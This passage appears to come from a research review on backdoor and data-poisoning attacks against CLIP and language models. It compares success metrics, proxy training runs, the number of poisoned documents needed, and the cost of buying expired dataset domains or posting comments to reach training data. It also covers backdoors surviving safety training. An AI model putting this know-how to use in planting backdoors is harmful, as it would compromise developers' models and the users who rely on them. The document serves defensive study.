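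The z-score does not take the target label into account. If a model gave every image with a checkerboard patch a vector close to "a photo of a chessboard", its z-score would be high, but an attacker who wanted the label "basketball" would have failed. Training on poisoned captions makes this unlikely, since the captions pull the images towards the target, but a high z-score does not rule it out. *CleanCLIP* (2023) found that images with a trigger formed a cluster far from the clean versions of the same images. This supports the idea that images with the trigger become alike, but it doesn't show how close they come to the target caption.

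The z-score also can't be read as a particular success rate. At a poison rate of 0.01%, Carlini and Terzis report a similarity that corresponds to a z-score of about 5, not far below the ceiling, but a zero-shot success rate of only 50%. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks at the same poison rate as almost perfectly successful. Differences in the attacks or models may explain the gap between the two success rates.

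An attack's success also depends on how people use the model. In the experiments on individual pictures, zero-shot classification was vulnerable exactly when the linear probe was, but with backdoors it could be vulnerable when the linear probe was not. A model has only one z-score for a given trigger and set of images, so the score can't predict both outcomes when they differ.

One possible explanation is that the poisoned image's vector moves close to the target captions but not to ordinary images of the target. Zero-shot classification compares the image with captions, so the attack succeeds. The linear probe was trained on ordinary images, so it may choose another label. *Test-Time Poisoned Sample Detection by Exploiting Shallow Malicious Matching in Backdoored CLIP* reports a related pattern, in which poisoned images match a specific caption but not the wider range of captions with the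 same meaning, which is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it.

People also use CLIP to search for images and to rank or select them. Xiang, Yang and Jiang point out that researchers usually test a CLIP backdoor on only a few tasks suited to the attack, which leaves its effect on other uses unclear. Their evaluation framework, DIFE, therefore requires a separate definition of success for each use.

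Carlini and Terzis wrote that others could train a few models with the best settings instead of repeating their full study. That would check whether the attack works, but not whether the z-score ranked the other settings correctly. It would be more informative to also count successful attacks in a few settings with low and middling z-scores.

### Scores that include the target

A simple improvement is to measure how close images with the trigger come to the target. *Defending Our Privacy With Backdoors* (2023) does this in an unusual setting, where researchers plant a backdoor to make a model forget a person's face. The person's face acts as the trigger, and the target Δ is the average vector of many faces. For a set Z of images of that person and a modified model M, the score is

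Sim = (1/|Z|) × Σ cos(M(x), Δ), summed over all x in Z.

In zero-shot classification, an image's similarity to the target label is not enough to show that an attack succeeded, because the image may be more similar to another label. *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP* (2026) describes the attacker's aim as making an image with the trigger much more similar to the target caption than the clean image was. That could happen without changing the predicted label. A better score would be the image's similarity to the target label minus its similarity to the closest other label. This margin is positive exactly when the attack succeeds on that image, and its size shows how close the result was.

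Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor Contrastive Learning via Bi-level Trigger Optimization*, compared a target-based score with attack success during training. They studied contrastive training on images alone, which teaches a model to give similar vectors to altered copies of the same image. Their score is the cosine similarity between the average vector of the images with the trigger and the average vector of the target class, divided by the average similarity among all classes. On CIFAR-10, two earlier attacks had low scores and success rates of 21% and 32%. Sun and colleagues designed a trigger to keep poisoned images close to the target class, and it had a higher score and a success rate of 91%. This is better evidence than a correlation alone, because they deliberately increased the closeness and success rose with it. But they compared only three attacks, and the new trigger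 may also have raised the success rate in other ways.

A stronger trigger can also make an attack less successful. Li, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks*, gradually strengthened a trigger that changes certain frequencies in an image. In image-only contrastive training, the success rate rose to 100% and then dropped quickly. They argue that a very strong trigger drowns out the image's original content, which connects poisoned images to the target class. The poisoned images would still resemble one another, so a z-score might stay high even though the attack failed. Li and colleagues did not compute z-scores, and the problem may be smaller in CLIP, where captions provide a separate connection to the target.

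Trigger strength may also explain a large disagreement between the two studies. Sun and colleagues measured a 32% success rate on CIFAR-10 for CTRL, an earlier attack that uses a frequency trigger. Li and colleagues measured 98% for an attack of the same type, with the same dataset, contrastive training method and poison rate.

Li and colleagues measured the connection with the target class using an entanglement ratio. For each clean image of the target class, they found its nearest neighbours in a mixture of clean and poisoned images, then calculated the share of neighbours that were poisoned. As they strengthened the trigger, this ratio rose and fell similarly to the success rate. In one contrastive model, about 31% of the neighbours were poisoned, roughly the same share as came from the target class.

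The entanglement ratio did not work as a measure of attack success for models trained on labelled images. On CIFAR-100, all three attacks that Li and colleagues tried on these models succeeded more than 80% of the time, but the poisoned images were no more mixed with the target class than images from other classes were. The classifier had learned to give two separate groups of images the same label, so anyone relying on the low entanglement ratio would have wrongly concluded that the attacks had failed.

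## Can a smaller or shorter training run stand in for the full one?

Even the most precise score needs a trained model to measure, and most teams can't afford full-scale training. Researchers therefore change the training run itself. They use a smaller model, train on less data, resume training from a published checkpoint, or skip pretraining and add the poison during fine-tuning. Each substitute depends on a different assumption:

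| Substitute | What it saves | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | Computation for every token | Small and large models respond to the poison in the same way, or the difference follows a known trend |
| Less data | Training time | The missing data would not have changed how the model learns or forgets the backdoor |
| Resuming from a checkpoint | All training before the checkpoint | Poison packed into a short stretch works like poison scattered over the whole run |
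| Fine-tuning | Nearly all of pretraining | A trained model picks up the behaviour in the same way as an untrained one |

Many experiments combine several of these substitutes. Even the full runs behind the 250-document claim are partly a substitute, because their models had at most 13 billion parameters and the largest commercial models have far more.

### Count and rate in the full runs

Souly and colleagues began each planted document with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then added the trigger and 400 to 900 randomly chosen tokens. They scattered these documents at random through the training data. They counted the attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50, because the model's output was noticeably degraded above that level. The attack succeeded at every model size with 250 planted documents, but at none with 100.

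The best evidence that the count matters more than the rate comes from comparing the failures with the successes. The documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, which gives these poison rates:

| Model size | Training tokens | Planted documents | Poison rate | Backdoor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 6 billion | 100 | 0.0028% | No |
| 600 million | 24 billion | 250 | 0.0018% | Yes |
| 2 billion | 20 billion | 100 | 0.0008% | No |
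| 2 billion | 80 billion | 250 | 0.0005% | Yes |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 250 | 0.00016% | Yes |

For each of the two smaller models, the attack succeeded at one rate but failed at a higher one, so the rate alone does not determine the outcome.

The experiment shows less precisely whether the required number of documents is constant. It tested only 100, 250 and 500 documents, so the true threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 250 and could differ between models. If the smallest model needed just over 100 documents and the largest just under 250, the requirement would have grown by a factor of about 2.5 while the number of parameters grew by a factor of about 22. The requirement would then scale roughly as model size to the power of 0.3. If that trend continued, a model with a trillion parameters would need about 900 documents.

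Measurements during training make such growth look unlikely. Souly and colleagues tracked perplexity as each model was trained on more of the poison, and the backdoors appeared at similar points for all sizes. With 500 documents, the results for all combinations of model and dataset overlapped. Even 900 documents would be a small number for an attacker to publish.

Research on images had already shown that poison rates are a poor basis for comparing attacks. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2021) tested several attacks on image classifiers at a fixed poison rate of 1% while varying the dataset size. Success rates changed with size but followed no consistent trend, and so did the ranking of the attacks. Results at 1% poison therefore can't be compared with results at the same rate on a larger dataset.

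These results don't support a constant count of poisoned images either. At a fixed poisoning rate, a larger dataset contains more poisoned images, so if only the count mattered, attack success should have risen steadily with dataset size. These attacks used subtle changes to images instead of an obvious trigger paired with gibberish, so they may well behave differently.

### Why gibberish?

Using gibberish as the backdoor's output is itself a shortcut. An attacker would more likely want a model that helps with harmful requests when it sees the trigger, but researchers can't measure that backdoor right after pretraining, because a model without safety training tends to continue a harmful request with harmful text with or without the trigger. To test it, they would first have to finish pretraining and then teach the model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests.

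Gibberish is abnormal at every stage of training, so Souly and colleagues could measure the backdoor throughout pretraining without any fine-tuning. But gibberish may be unusually easy to learn, because the model only has to stop producing sensible text, while a harmful answer has to be coherent and relevant. Hu and colleagues' command-running backdoor barely worked with 2,500 documents, which suggests that the difference can be large.

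For experiments that needed less compute, Souly and colleagues chose a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German. The switch is easy to detect automatically, and a model doesn't score higher just because it is more capable. The backdoor also requires the model to produce meaningful text, which makes it a somewhat better stand-in for a harmful behaviour.

### Training on less data

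An earlier study did test harmful behaviours after post-training, and saved money by using less data. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, trained models of about 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, about 5% of the full dataset. They made 0.1% of the tokens poisonous and tried four attacks:

- producing gibberish after a trigger;
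- repeating the prompt after a trigger, which could reveal confidential instructions;
- complying with harmful requests after a trigger;
- favouring a particular product or a false fact, with no trigger.

They then post-trained the models to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests. All the attacks except the one on harmful requests still had a measurable effect. This is a fairly weak standard, since it requires only a difference from a clean model. The gibberish attack was much stronger and worked on up to 100% of prompts.

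Zhang and colleagues also tried the gibberish attack at lower rates. It still clearly worked at 0.001%, or one million poisoned tokens, but not at 0.0001%, or 100,000. Souly and colleagues' threshold of between 100 and 250 documents, or 168,000 to 420,000 tokens, falls inside that range. The agreement is encouraging but only approximate, because the two teams defined gibberish differently and Zhang and colleagues planted much shorter documents, so a million tokens probably meant thousands of them. Every model in the earlier study trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so its results alone could not separate the effect of the amount of poisoned data from the effect of its share of the training data.

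The failed attack shows how a shortened run can mislead. When the trigger appeared in a harmful request, the poisoned models often produced incoherent text instead of refusing or complying. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models may not have trained for long enough to learn such a complex response. If so, the attack failed because of the smaller dataset, and a fully trained model might have learned the backdoor. Safety training may also have removed the backdoor, and the experiment can't show which explanation is correct.

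Zhang and colleagues planned to release 105 saved models, covering seven poisoning settings, five model sizes and three stages of training, along with code that regenerates the exact poisoned data. This would let other teams repeat the post-training and evaluation without paying for the pretraining.

### Resuming from a checkpoint

For their German-switching experiments, Souly and colleagues resumed training the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model at step 71,000 of 143,000 and continued for up to 300 steps, about 0.2% of the original run. In each poisoned example, they inserted three Latin words as the trigger and replaced the next 300 tokens with a German translation.

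In the resumed runs, as in the full runs, success depended on the number of poisoned examples across poison rates from 0.1% to 5%. But the resumed runs used a different backdoor and a different family of models, so they support the general pattern but provide little evidence about the figure of 250.

One exception was that when each batch contained more poisoned examples, the model needed to see more of them before the attack worked. Souly and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour. A batch produces only one update even if it contains 500 poisoned examples, so many of those examples add little.

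In an extreme version of the experiment, with batches made entirely of poisoned examples, the attack reached a high success rate after four batches, or 4,096 examples. A team that ran only this test and reported the number of examples would have made the model look much harder to poison than it was. Anyone who reports a poison count from a resumed run should therefore also say how many batches contained the poison.

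Souly and colleagues also used this extreme version to test whether earlier clean training protects a model. They added poisoned batches at steps 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000, and all three models learned the backdoor equally quickly. They used the same low learning rate (the size of each update) at all three points to isolate the effect of the clean data. With the original learning rates, the number of batches needed was similar, but the results from the earliest checkpoint were noisier. Earlier clean training therefore seems to offer little protection.

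Resumed runs barely test the effect of clean data between poisoned examples. In the 13-billion-parameter run, the model saw an average of about one billion clean tokens between poisoned documents. In a resumed run with a poison rate of 0.1%, the gap was about two million tokens, or roughly one batch. If a model slowly forgets poisoned examples, it would have about 500 times as much training to forget each one in the full run. Gibberish backdoors survived these gaps in the full runs, but the resumed runs alone are not enough to infer that the German backdoor would.

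There is good evidence that models forget. When Souly and colleagues continued training on clean data for at least another 1,700 steps, the German backdoor gradually weakened. All the models started with a success rate close to 100%, but how fast the backdoor weakened depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poison. One backdoor faded faster than another at first but was stronger after 3,000 steps. With only three mixtures, the researchers drew no conclusion about which features make a backdoor last.

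In another test, they added five fully poisoned batches near the end of training and finished the run on clean data. The attack's success rate fell quickly at first and then more and more slowly, leaving a weaker backdoor at the end. Measuring right after the poisoned batches can therefore greatly overstate what an attacker would achieve against a finished model. Continuing to train on clean data and reporting the whole curve is more informative.

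### Fine-tuning instead of pretraining

Fine-tuning takes even less compute, and it lets researchers test harmful behaviour directly. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model that already had safety training, to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. They varied the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data.

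They summarised the results with a formula for the attack success rate, where n is the size of the dataset and β the number of poisoned examples:

ASR = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

To reach a success rate of 50%, the formula requires about 17 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 20 in a dataset of 100,000, so a dataset 100 times larger needs only three or four more. But a computer search chose the formula from many candidates, and Souly and colleagues warn that slightly different data could have produced another. The formula also can't give a success rate above 86%, although one of their models reached 96%.

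They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service to switch to German. With 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 training examples, the success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. The learning rate had a much larger effect than the dataset size. On the smallest dataset, raising the learning rate 16-fold cut the number of poisoned examples needed from 90 to 20. That number is nearly constant only while the training settings stay the same, so a result from one fine-tuning setup should not be applied to another, let alone to pretraining.

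The position of the poison matters too. In the Llama experiments, the attack worked best when the poisoned examples were spread evenly through the data. Putting them all at the end also worked if there were at least 100 and the learning rate stayed constant. When the learning rate fell towards zero during training, as it often does in practice, poison at the end had little effect. The effect of poison at the beginning faded as training continued, and 100,000 clean examples reduced the success rate almost to zero.

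Further training can remove a backdoor especially quickly if it targets the unwanted behaviour. Souly and colleagues imitated safety training by teaching their German-switching models to answer German questions in English. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples brought the attack success rate below 30%, and for the poisoned Pythia model, 2,000 brought it close to zero.

This may help explain why Zhang and colleagues' backdoor for complying with harmful requests disappeared while their gibberish backdoor survived. Safety training directly teaches models not to comply with harmful requests, but ordinary post-training contains little that would teach a model not to produce gibberish after a strange phrase. If this explanation is right, the gibberish backdoor is a poor guide to whether more harmful backdoors would survive, because developers train specifically against the harmful ones.

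*Sleeper Agents* (2024), an earlier paper, seems to contradict it. Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors by fine-tuning and found that they survived safety training, particularly in larger models. Zhang and colleagues note that this gives the attacker a large amount of poisoned data after pretraining, unlike scattering a few documents over the web. They expect training from scratch to behave quite differently from fine-tuning. But the two studies also used different models and safety training, so the disagreement can't be attributed to the stage of training alone.

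Schwarzschild and colleagues made a more controlled comparison with images, poisoning 1% of the training data in both of their tests. In the fine-tuning test, they took a model already trained on other images and retrained only its final layer on 2,500 images, 25 of them poisoned. In the other test, they trained whole models from scratch on 50,000 images, 500 of them poisoned.

One attack, Bullseye Polytope, succeeded against fine-tuning 85% of the time when the attacker had a copy of the model and 8.5% when the attacker did not. Against training from scratch, it succeeded 2.3% of the time, even with 20 times as many poisoned pictures. On another dataset, TinyImageNet, the corresponding rates were 100%, 10.5% and 44%. When the attacker had no copy of the model, fine-tuning was easier to attack than training from scratch on the first dataset but harder on TinyImageNet, so no simple correction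 could turn a fine-tuning result into an estimate for full training.

For language models, fine-tuning results have so far matched pretraining results on whether the number of poisoned examples or their share of the training data matters more. Fine-tuning is much less reliable for estimating how many examples an attacker needs or how long the backdoor will last.

### Does the new theory limit the constant-count result?

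A recent theory describes the effect of poisoning in terms of the rate, which might seem to conflict with a constant count. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, trained models of 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters with different shares of poisoned data and measured how much worse they became at predicting ordinary text. If P is a model's perplexity on clean text and ε is the poison rate, the damage is

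Δ(ε) = P_poisoned(ε) / P_clean − 1

The damage Δ roughly followed a power law in the poisoning rate ε, Δ ≈ Cε^a. The exponent a determines how quickly the damage shrinks as the poison becomes rarer. Halving the rate halves the damage when a is 1 and cuts it to a quarter when a is 2.

Standard mathematical models of training predict an exponent of 2. A small amount of poison shifts the model's parameters by an amount proportional to ε. If the clean model was at its optimum, where the slope of the loss is zero, the loss grows with the square of that shift. Halder and colleagues measured exponents that were not whole numbers, so they looked for a feature of real training that this argument leaves out.

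Their explanation involves rare but very informative examples. They studied a simplified problem, a form of linear regression, in which the chance of an example having a size above t is t^(−q). A smaller q means more extreme examples. The training method limits how much any one example can influence the result. A high limit preserves more of the information in the rare clean examples but also gives the poison more influence. With the best possible limit, the exponent depends on how much data there is for each parameter:

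- when data is limited, a = q / (q + 2);
- when data is plentiful, a = 2 − 2/q.

For q = 2, the exponent is 0.5 when data is scarce and 1 when it is plentiful, so cutting the poison rate to a tenth would leave about 32% of the damage in the first case and 10% in the second. The exponents differ because a poisoned example in scarce data may be almost the only information about some part of the problem, which makes the error there large, while plentiful clean examples dilute the poison everywhere. Simulations of the simplified problem matched both predictions.

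This is compatible with Souly and colleagues' result, because the two studies measured different things. A good backdoor leaves a model's ordinary behaviour unchanged. Suppose an attacker plants 250 documents and the developer doubles the clean data. The poison rate halves, so the theory predicts less damage to ordinary text, but the model may still produce gibberish whenever it sees the trigger. In that case, the backdoor would be just as effective but harder to notice.

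Halder and colleagues used poison that contained a trigger and evaluated their models on poisoned text, but their scaling plots use only the clean text. A similar analysis of the poisoned text could test the constant-count claim more directly. Their poison rates were higher than those in most attack studies, and they warn that the power law may not continue to very low rates.

The law's measured exponent changed with model size and length of training, so a team that fitted the law to a small model, or to an early checkpoint of a large one, could badly misjudge the damage to the finished model. Small models and early checkpoints might also be misleading about backdoors. The two largest models in Souly and colleagues' full runs trained on only about 20 tokens per parameter, compared with 250 for Donaghy and colleagues' open model, so those runs did not test whether the constant count holds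 at the higher ratio.

The link between the simplified problem and real language models is still tentative because it relies on several assumptions about how training works. The paper also lists 39.9 billion training tokens for the largest model, although its stated formula gives about 20 billion. If the larger figure is correct, differences between that model's results and those of the smaller models could come from its extra training as well as its size.

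### How small can a proxy model be?

Outside security, researchers have tested small proxy models more systematically, usually to choose training data. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) trained models of several sizes on each of ten datasets and checked whether the datasets that gave a small model a lower loss did the same for a model with 760 million parameters.

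Across the datasets, the losses of proxies with 57 million parameters were generally highly correlated with those of the large model. These proxies had about 13 times fewer parameters than the large model but used 175 times less compute, because smaller models also train on less data. The smallest proxies, with 40 million parameters and 370 times less compute, were less reliable. Their results agreed well with the large model's on four of the six test sets, but much less well on the two question-answering tests, SQuAD and TriviaQA.

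On some tests, the small models did no better than random guessing, but their losses still predicted which datasets would help the large model. This is another reason to evaluate small models with continuous scores rather than counts of successes.

How small a proxy can be also depends on its purpose. Khaddaj and colleagues used proxies to select individual training documents for a large model. The benefit began to shrink when the proxy used about a quarter of the large model's compute, although even the smallest proxy they tried was much better than random selection. A proxy that can compare whole datasets may therefore be too small to judge the effect of individual documents, a task closer to the problem in poisoning.

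Applying these results to backdoors is a large extrapolation. Khaddaj and colleagues changed the entire training set and measured average performance, whereas a backdoor attacker changes a tiny part of it and wants to affect only inputs with a trigger. The largest model in their study was also barely bigger than the smallest one that Souly and colleagues trained from scratch.

There is some direct evidence that model size changes the effect of poisoning. Zhang and colleagues found that the trigger that made a model repeat its prompt was slightly less effective than an ordinary handwritten attack on the smallest model, but more effective on the larger ones. If they had tested only the smallest model, the poisoning would have seemed to offer no advantage over the handwritten attack. For the other attacks, they saw no clear pattern with model size.

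Size can also affect defences. *Pick your Poison* (Lukas and Kerschbaum, 2023) found that backdoors in larger image models and datasets were easier to detect but harder to remove. Neural Cleanse, a defence that tries to reconstruct the trigger, often missed backdoors in small models, but reproduced the trigger accurately when it did find one. In larger models it detected the backdoor but often failed to recover the exact trigger, which a defender needs to remove the backdoor. A test on small models would therefore underestimate how well the defence detects backdoors in larger models and overestimate how well it recovers their triggers.

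### The learning rate can reverse a result

Even when a proxy is large enough, its training settings can change the conclusion. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 ways of preparing training data, including different filters, mixtures and deduplication methods. In one test with a 125-million-parameter model, the DCLM dataset beat a version with stricter deduplication, but slightly increasing the learning rate reversed the result.

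Researchers usually give every proxy the same settings to make the comparison fair. Wang and colleagues argue this is misleading, because developers tune a large model's settings to suit its data. Wang's team therefore tuned the large models separately for each dataset, a major reason the project took more than 20,000 training runs. With standard learning rates, the rank correlation between proxies and large models was below 0.75, where 1 means both put the datasets in the same order.

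Their remedy is to train the proxy with a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual, typically between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁶. This raised the correlation above 0.92 for three families of small models. A simplified calculation for a single update shows why it might help. If η is the learning rate, g the gradient on the training data, g_val the gradient on the test data and H the curvature of the test loss, the change in the test loss is approximately

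−η (g_val · g) + ½η² (gᵀHg)

The first term measures how well the training data steers the model towards better performance on the test. The second depends on the curvature and can reverse the ranking of two datasets, but it contains η², so it shrinks much faster than the first as the learning rate falls. Wang and colleagues proved a related result for a simple type of model, but tested language models only up to a billion parameters.

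Training the proxy with a very low learning rate could distort the results of a poisoning experiment. When Souly and colleagues lowered the learning rate in fine-tuning, the models needed more poisoned examples to learn the backdoor. Such a proxy might still rank two attacks correctly, though nobody has shown this in the experiments described here. But it would probably make both attacks look weaker than they would in a normal training run, and might miss them altogether.

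## What can be predicted without training on poisoned data?

All the substitutes in the previous section involve training a model on poisoned data. Researchers can avoid that by measuring how much of a dataset an attacker could control, by looking for signs of vulnerability in clean models, or by estimating how much each training item affects a model they already have.

### What does it cost to control part of a dataset?

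The $60 estimate for LAION-400M comes from Carlini and colleagues. To measure how exposed the dataset was, they looked up each of its domain names from two data centres in May 2022 and again in August, and counted a domain as expired if all four lookups failed. They then checked which expired domains a registrar was offering for sale, left out those that speculators held, and ranked the rest by price per image.

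At least 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 41,000 images, was available for $60, and at least 0.05%, or about 204,000 images, for $1,000. Because the cheapest images are bought first, spending about 17 times as much buys only roughly five times as many images.

Controlling an address is useful to an attacker only if someone later downloads from it. Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged requests for a year. They counted a visitor as downloading the dataset only if it requested at least 90% of the dataset's images on those domains and those images made up at least half of its requests. By this measure, people downloaded LAION-400M at least ten times a month and the older CC3M at least 29 times a month. These figures are from before LAION published hashes.

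Carlini and colleagues inferred that poisoning 0.01% of a dataset was enough to change a model, because Carlini and Terzis had planted backdoors in CLIP by poisoning that share of CC3M. But CC3M is more than 100 times smaller than LAION-400M, and the attacker in the CC3M study also wrote the captions. Someone who buys an expired domain can change the picture but not the caption in the published index.

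They therefore trained one CLIP model on a copy of LAION-400M with poisoned images and unchanged captions. To save money, they tested 20 attacks in that model, each with 1,000 poisoned images. Ten were the mislabelling attempts described earlier, and six of those worked. The other ten were meant to make Stable Diffusion's safety filter, which compares CLIP vectors, block a harmless picture. Nine of these worked, although the paper's main text gives the rate as above 90%.

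The run shows that an attacker does not need to control the captions, but it gives only a rough estimate of how often the attacks work. Six of the ten mislabelling attempts succeeded, and even if the attempts were independent, the 95% interval for the success rate would be 26% to 88%.

### When a percentage misleads

In LAION-400M, 1,000 images are 0.00025% of the dataset, 40 times below the supposed threshold of 0.01%. (An appendix gives 0.000025%, which must be a slip.) The threshold came from CC3M, where 0.01% is about 300 images, compared with about 41,000 in LAION-400M. If the outcome depends on the number of poisoned images, as it seems to for language models, the threshold to carry over to another dataset is a few hundred images, not a percentage.

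Percentages can also make large datasets look safer than they are. The shares in this table are Carlini and colleagues' lower bounds for a budget of $1,000:

| Dataset | Images in dataset | Share for $1,000 | Images for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 60,000 | 0.32% | 190 |
| CC3M | 3.3 million | 0.08% | 2,600 |
| LAION-400M | 408 million | 0.05% | 204,000 |
| LAION-2B-en | 2.3 billion | 0.01% | 232,000 |

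PubFig has the largest share of exposed images among these datasets and LAION-2B-en the smallest, but ranking them by the number of exposed images reverses the order.

The count also affects the price of an attack. At the average price in the $60 estimate, 1,000 images would cost about $1.50. That is less than the price of a single domain name, so one well-chosen domain might be enough. An attacker who needs images with particular captions has less choice. For each of the two goals in the CLIP run, the team allowed up to $1,000 for 10,000 suitable images, or 10 cents each.

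### Comments on other people's websites

An attacker does not have to own a web page to add text to it. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied attackers who post comments in public discussions. They broke down the chance that a comment reaches the training data into three factors:

P(included) = P(page accepts comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page survives filtering)

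For the first factor, they scanned 181,857 pages from a Common Crawl snapshot from late 2025 and found comments on 3.4% of them. To avoid harming real websites, they simulated the rest. In saved copies of the pages, they replaced existing comments with their own questions and answers, which averaged about 38 words. The text extraction program behind Dolma 3 kept 71.9% of these. They then ran the Dolma 3 filters. Rules about length, symbols and repetition let through 28.8% of the pages, the language filter 40.4% of those, and the quality filter 47.1% of what remained, which left 5.5%. Together,

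0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%.

(The paper's introduction gives 0.15%.) Graf and colleagues point out that this is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3. But an attacker would reach 0.13% only by commenting on every page that allows it, which would be about 8.6 billion of the 252.6 billion page copies that Ai2 started with for Olmo 3.

Graf and colleagues estimate how many pages a smaller attack would have to target by dividing the number of documents the attacker wants in the training data by the probability of inclusion. For 250 documents, that is about 190,000 pages (250 / 0.0013), and they give a range of 100,000 to 1 million. This probably overstates the number of attempts needed, because the probability includes the 96.6% of pages without comments, which an attacker can skip. On pages that accept comments, the chance of inclusion is about 4% (0.719 × 0.055),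 so roughly 6,300 comments would be enough.

However, 250 comments contain much less text than the 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' experiment, which averaged 1,680 tokens each. A 38-word comment has about 50. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training. When Graf and colleagues tested this, rewriting removed the poison meant to cause gibberish or make a model repeat its instructions, but about two thirds of the claims meant to change a model's opinions survived. An exposure estimate for one type of poison therefore can't be combined with a threshold for another.

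Advertising networks also let outsiders put content on other people's pages, but Graf and colleagues found that this content does not reach text datasets built from Common Crawl, because advertisements load through scripts that the crawler does not run. The estimate for comments applies to only one filtering pipeline, and it may be too high because some websites block automated posts in ways that a saved page does not show.

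### Did the comments change the models?

Graf and colleagues then trained models on known amounts of this poison. Each comment favoured one of two companies, such as Citroën over Renault or Boeing over Airbus. The models had 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters and trained on about 40 tokens per parameter. The test was how often a model gave a higher probability to a statement in favour of the attacker's choice than to the same statement with the names swapped. Clean models did so 52% to 55% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points the poison added, before and after fine-tuning on clean conversations and safety examples:

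| Model size | 0.001% poison, before | 0.1% poison, before | 0.001% poison, after | 0.1% poison, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 18.6 | 1.8 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 20.1 | 3.1 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 19.6 | 4.2 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 20.7 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 19.0 | 2.3 | 2.6 |

At the lower rate, the effect before fine-tuning almost quadrupled from the smallest model to the largest. The largest model also trained on 20 times as much text, and therefore 20 times as much poison, so the increase may not mean that larger models are easier to poison. Comparing models that trained on similar amounts of poison is fairer. The 65-million-parameter model trained on about 260,000 poisoned tokens at a rate of 0.01% and shifted by 9.5 points. The 709-million-parameter model trained on about 284,000 at a tenth of that rate and shifted by 11.1. This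 supports the idea that the amount of poison matters more than its share of the training data. Another pair of models fits this idea less well, because with 500,000 to 600,000 poisoned tokens, the 150-million-parameter model shifted by 16.0 points and the largest by only 11.2.

Fine-tuning removed more of the effect from the larger models. At the 0.1% rate, the smallest model kept about 40% of the shift and the largest about 14%. Using the smallest model as a proxy would therefore have overestimated how much of the effect remains in larger models after fine-tuning. The remaining shifts of two or three points in the largest models are hard to distinguish from noise, since the fine-tuned clean models ranged from 51.3% to 56.5%.

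In these experiments, the largest model saw about 520,000 poisoned tokens at the lowest rate, or some 10,000 comments. If 4% of comments get through, an attacker would have to post roughly 260,000 of them, and the effect mostly disappeared after fine-tuning.

### Which targets are easy to attack?

Some targets are much easier to attack than others, even when the attacker controls the same amount of data. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to identify the easier targets using only clean models in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* They studied the attack from *Witches' Brew*, which aims to make a model give one particular picture a label chosen by the attacker.

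They first measured how much attack success varies. They took 100 pictures of planes from CIFAR-10, attacked each one with all nine wrong labels, and trained eight models for each of the 900 combinations, poisoning 1% of the training images. The average success rate was 78.94%. The attack worked every time for 58.67% of the combinations and less than 40% of the time for 17.44%. The average for a random sample of pictures therefore depends heavily on how many easy ones it contains.

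Xu and colleagues expected pictures that clean models find hard to classify to be easier to attack. They measured this with ergodic prediction accuracy (EPA), the share of correct predictions over many training runs and many points in each run:

EPA = (1 / MN) × Σ 1[f_mn(x) = y], summed over all runs m and epochs n

M is the number of runs with different random starting values, and N is the number of epochs, or passes through the training data, per run. The model from run m after epoch n is f_mn, x is the picture, and y is its true label. The bracketed term is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. With 100 runs of 40 epochs, each picture gets 4,000 predictions.

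EPA requires the true label, which a defender may not have. The dominant prediction score (DPS) uses the most common prediction instead:

DPS = the largest value, over all labels c, of (1 / MN) × Σ 1[f_mn(x) = c]

Suppose the models classify a picture as a car 3,000 times, a truck 900 times and a ship 100 times. If the picture shows a car, EPA and DPS are both 0.75. If it shows a truck, EPA falls to 0.225 but DPS remains 0.75. On CIFAR-10, the most common prediction was correct for 99.55% of the fifth of pictures with the highest DPS, compared with 80.24% of all pictures.

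To test EPA, Xu and colleagues attacked the 50 pictures with the highest scores and the 50 with the lowest in each of the ten classes, which took 72,000 trials. For planes, the attack succeeded 47.28% of the time on high-EPA pictures and 93.83% on low-EPA ones. Some of the low-EPA successes may not be due to the attack, because clean models sometimes gave pictures the attacker's label anyway, in 1,135 of the 9,000 combinations of picture and label. Even if all of these involved low-EPA pictures, excluding them would lower that group's success rate only to about 92%.

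The difference between the extremes is large, but EPA predicts little about ordinary pictures. In a random sample of 200 planes, its correlation with attack success was −0.144, which accounted for about 2% of the variation, and the correlation for DPS was −0.095. Both correlations were stronger for another attack, Bullseye Polytope, at −0.511 for EPA and −0.390 for DPS.

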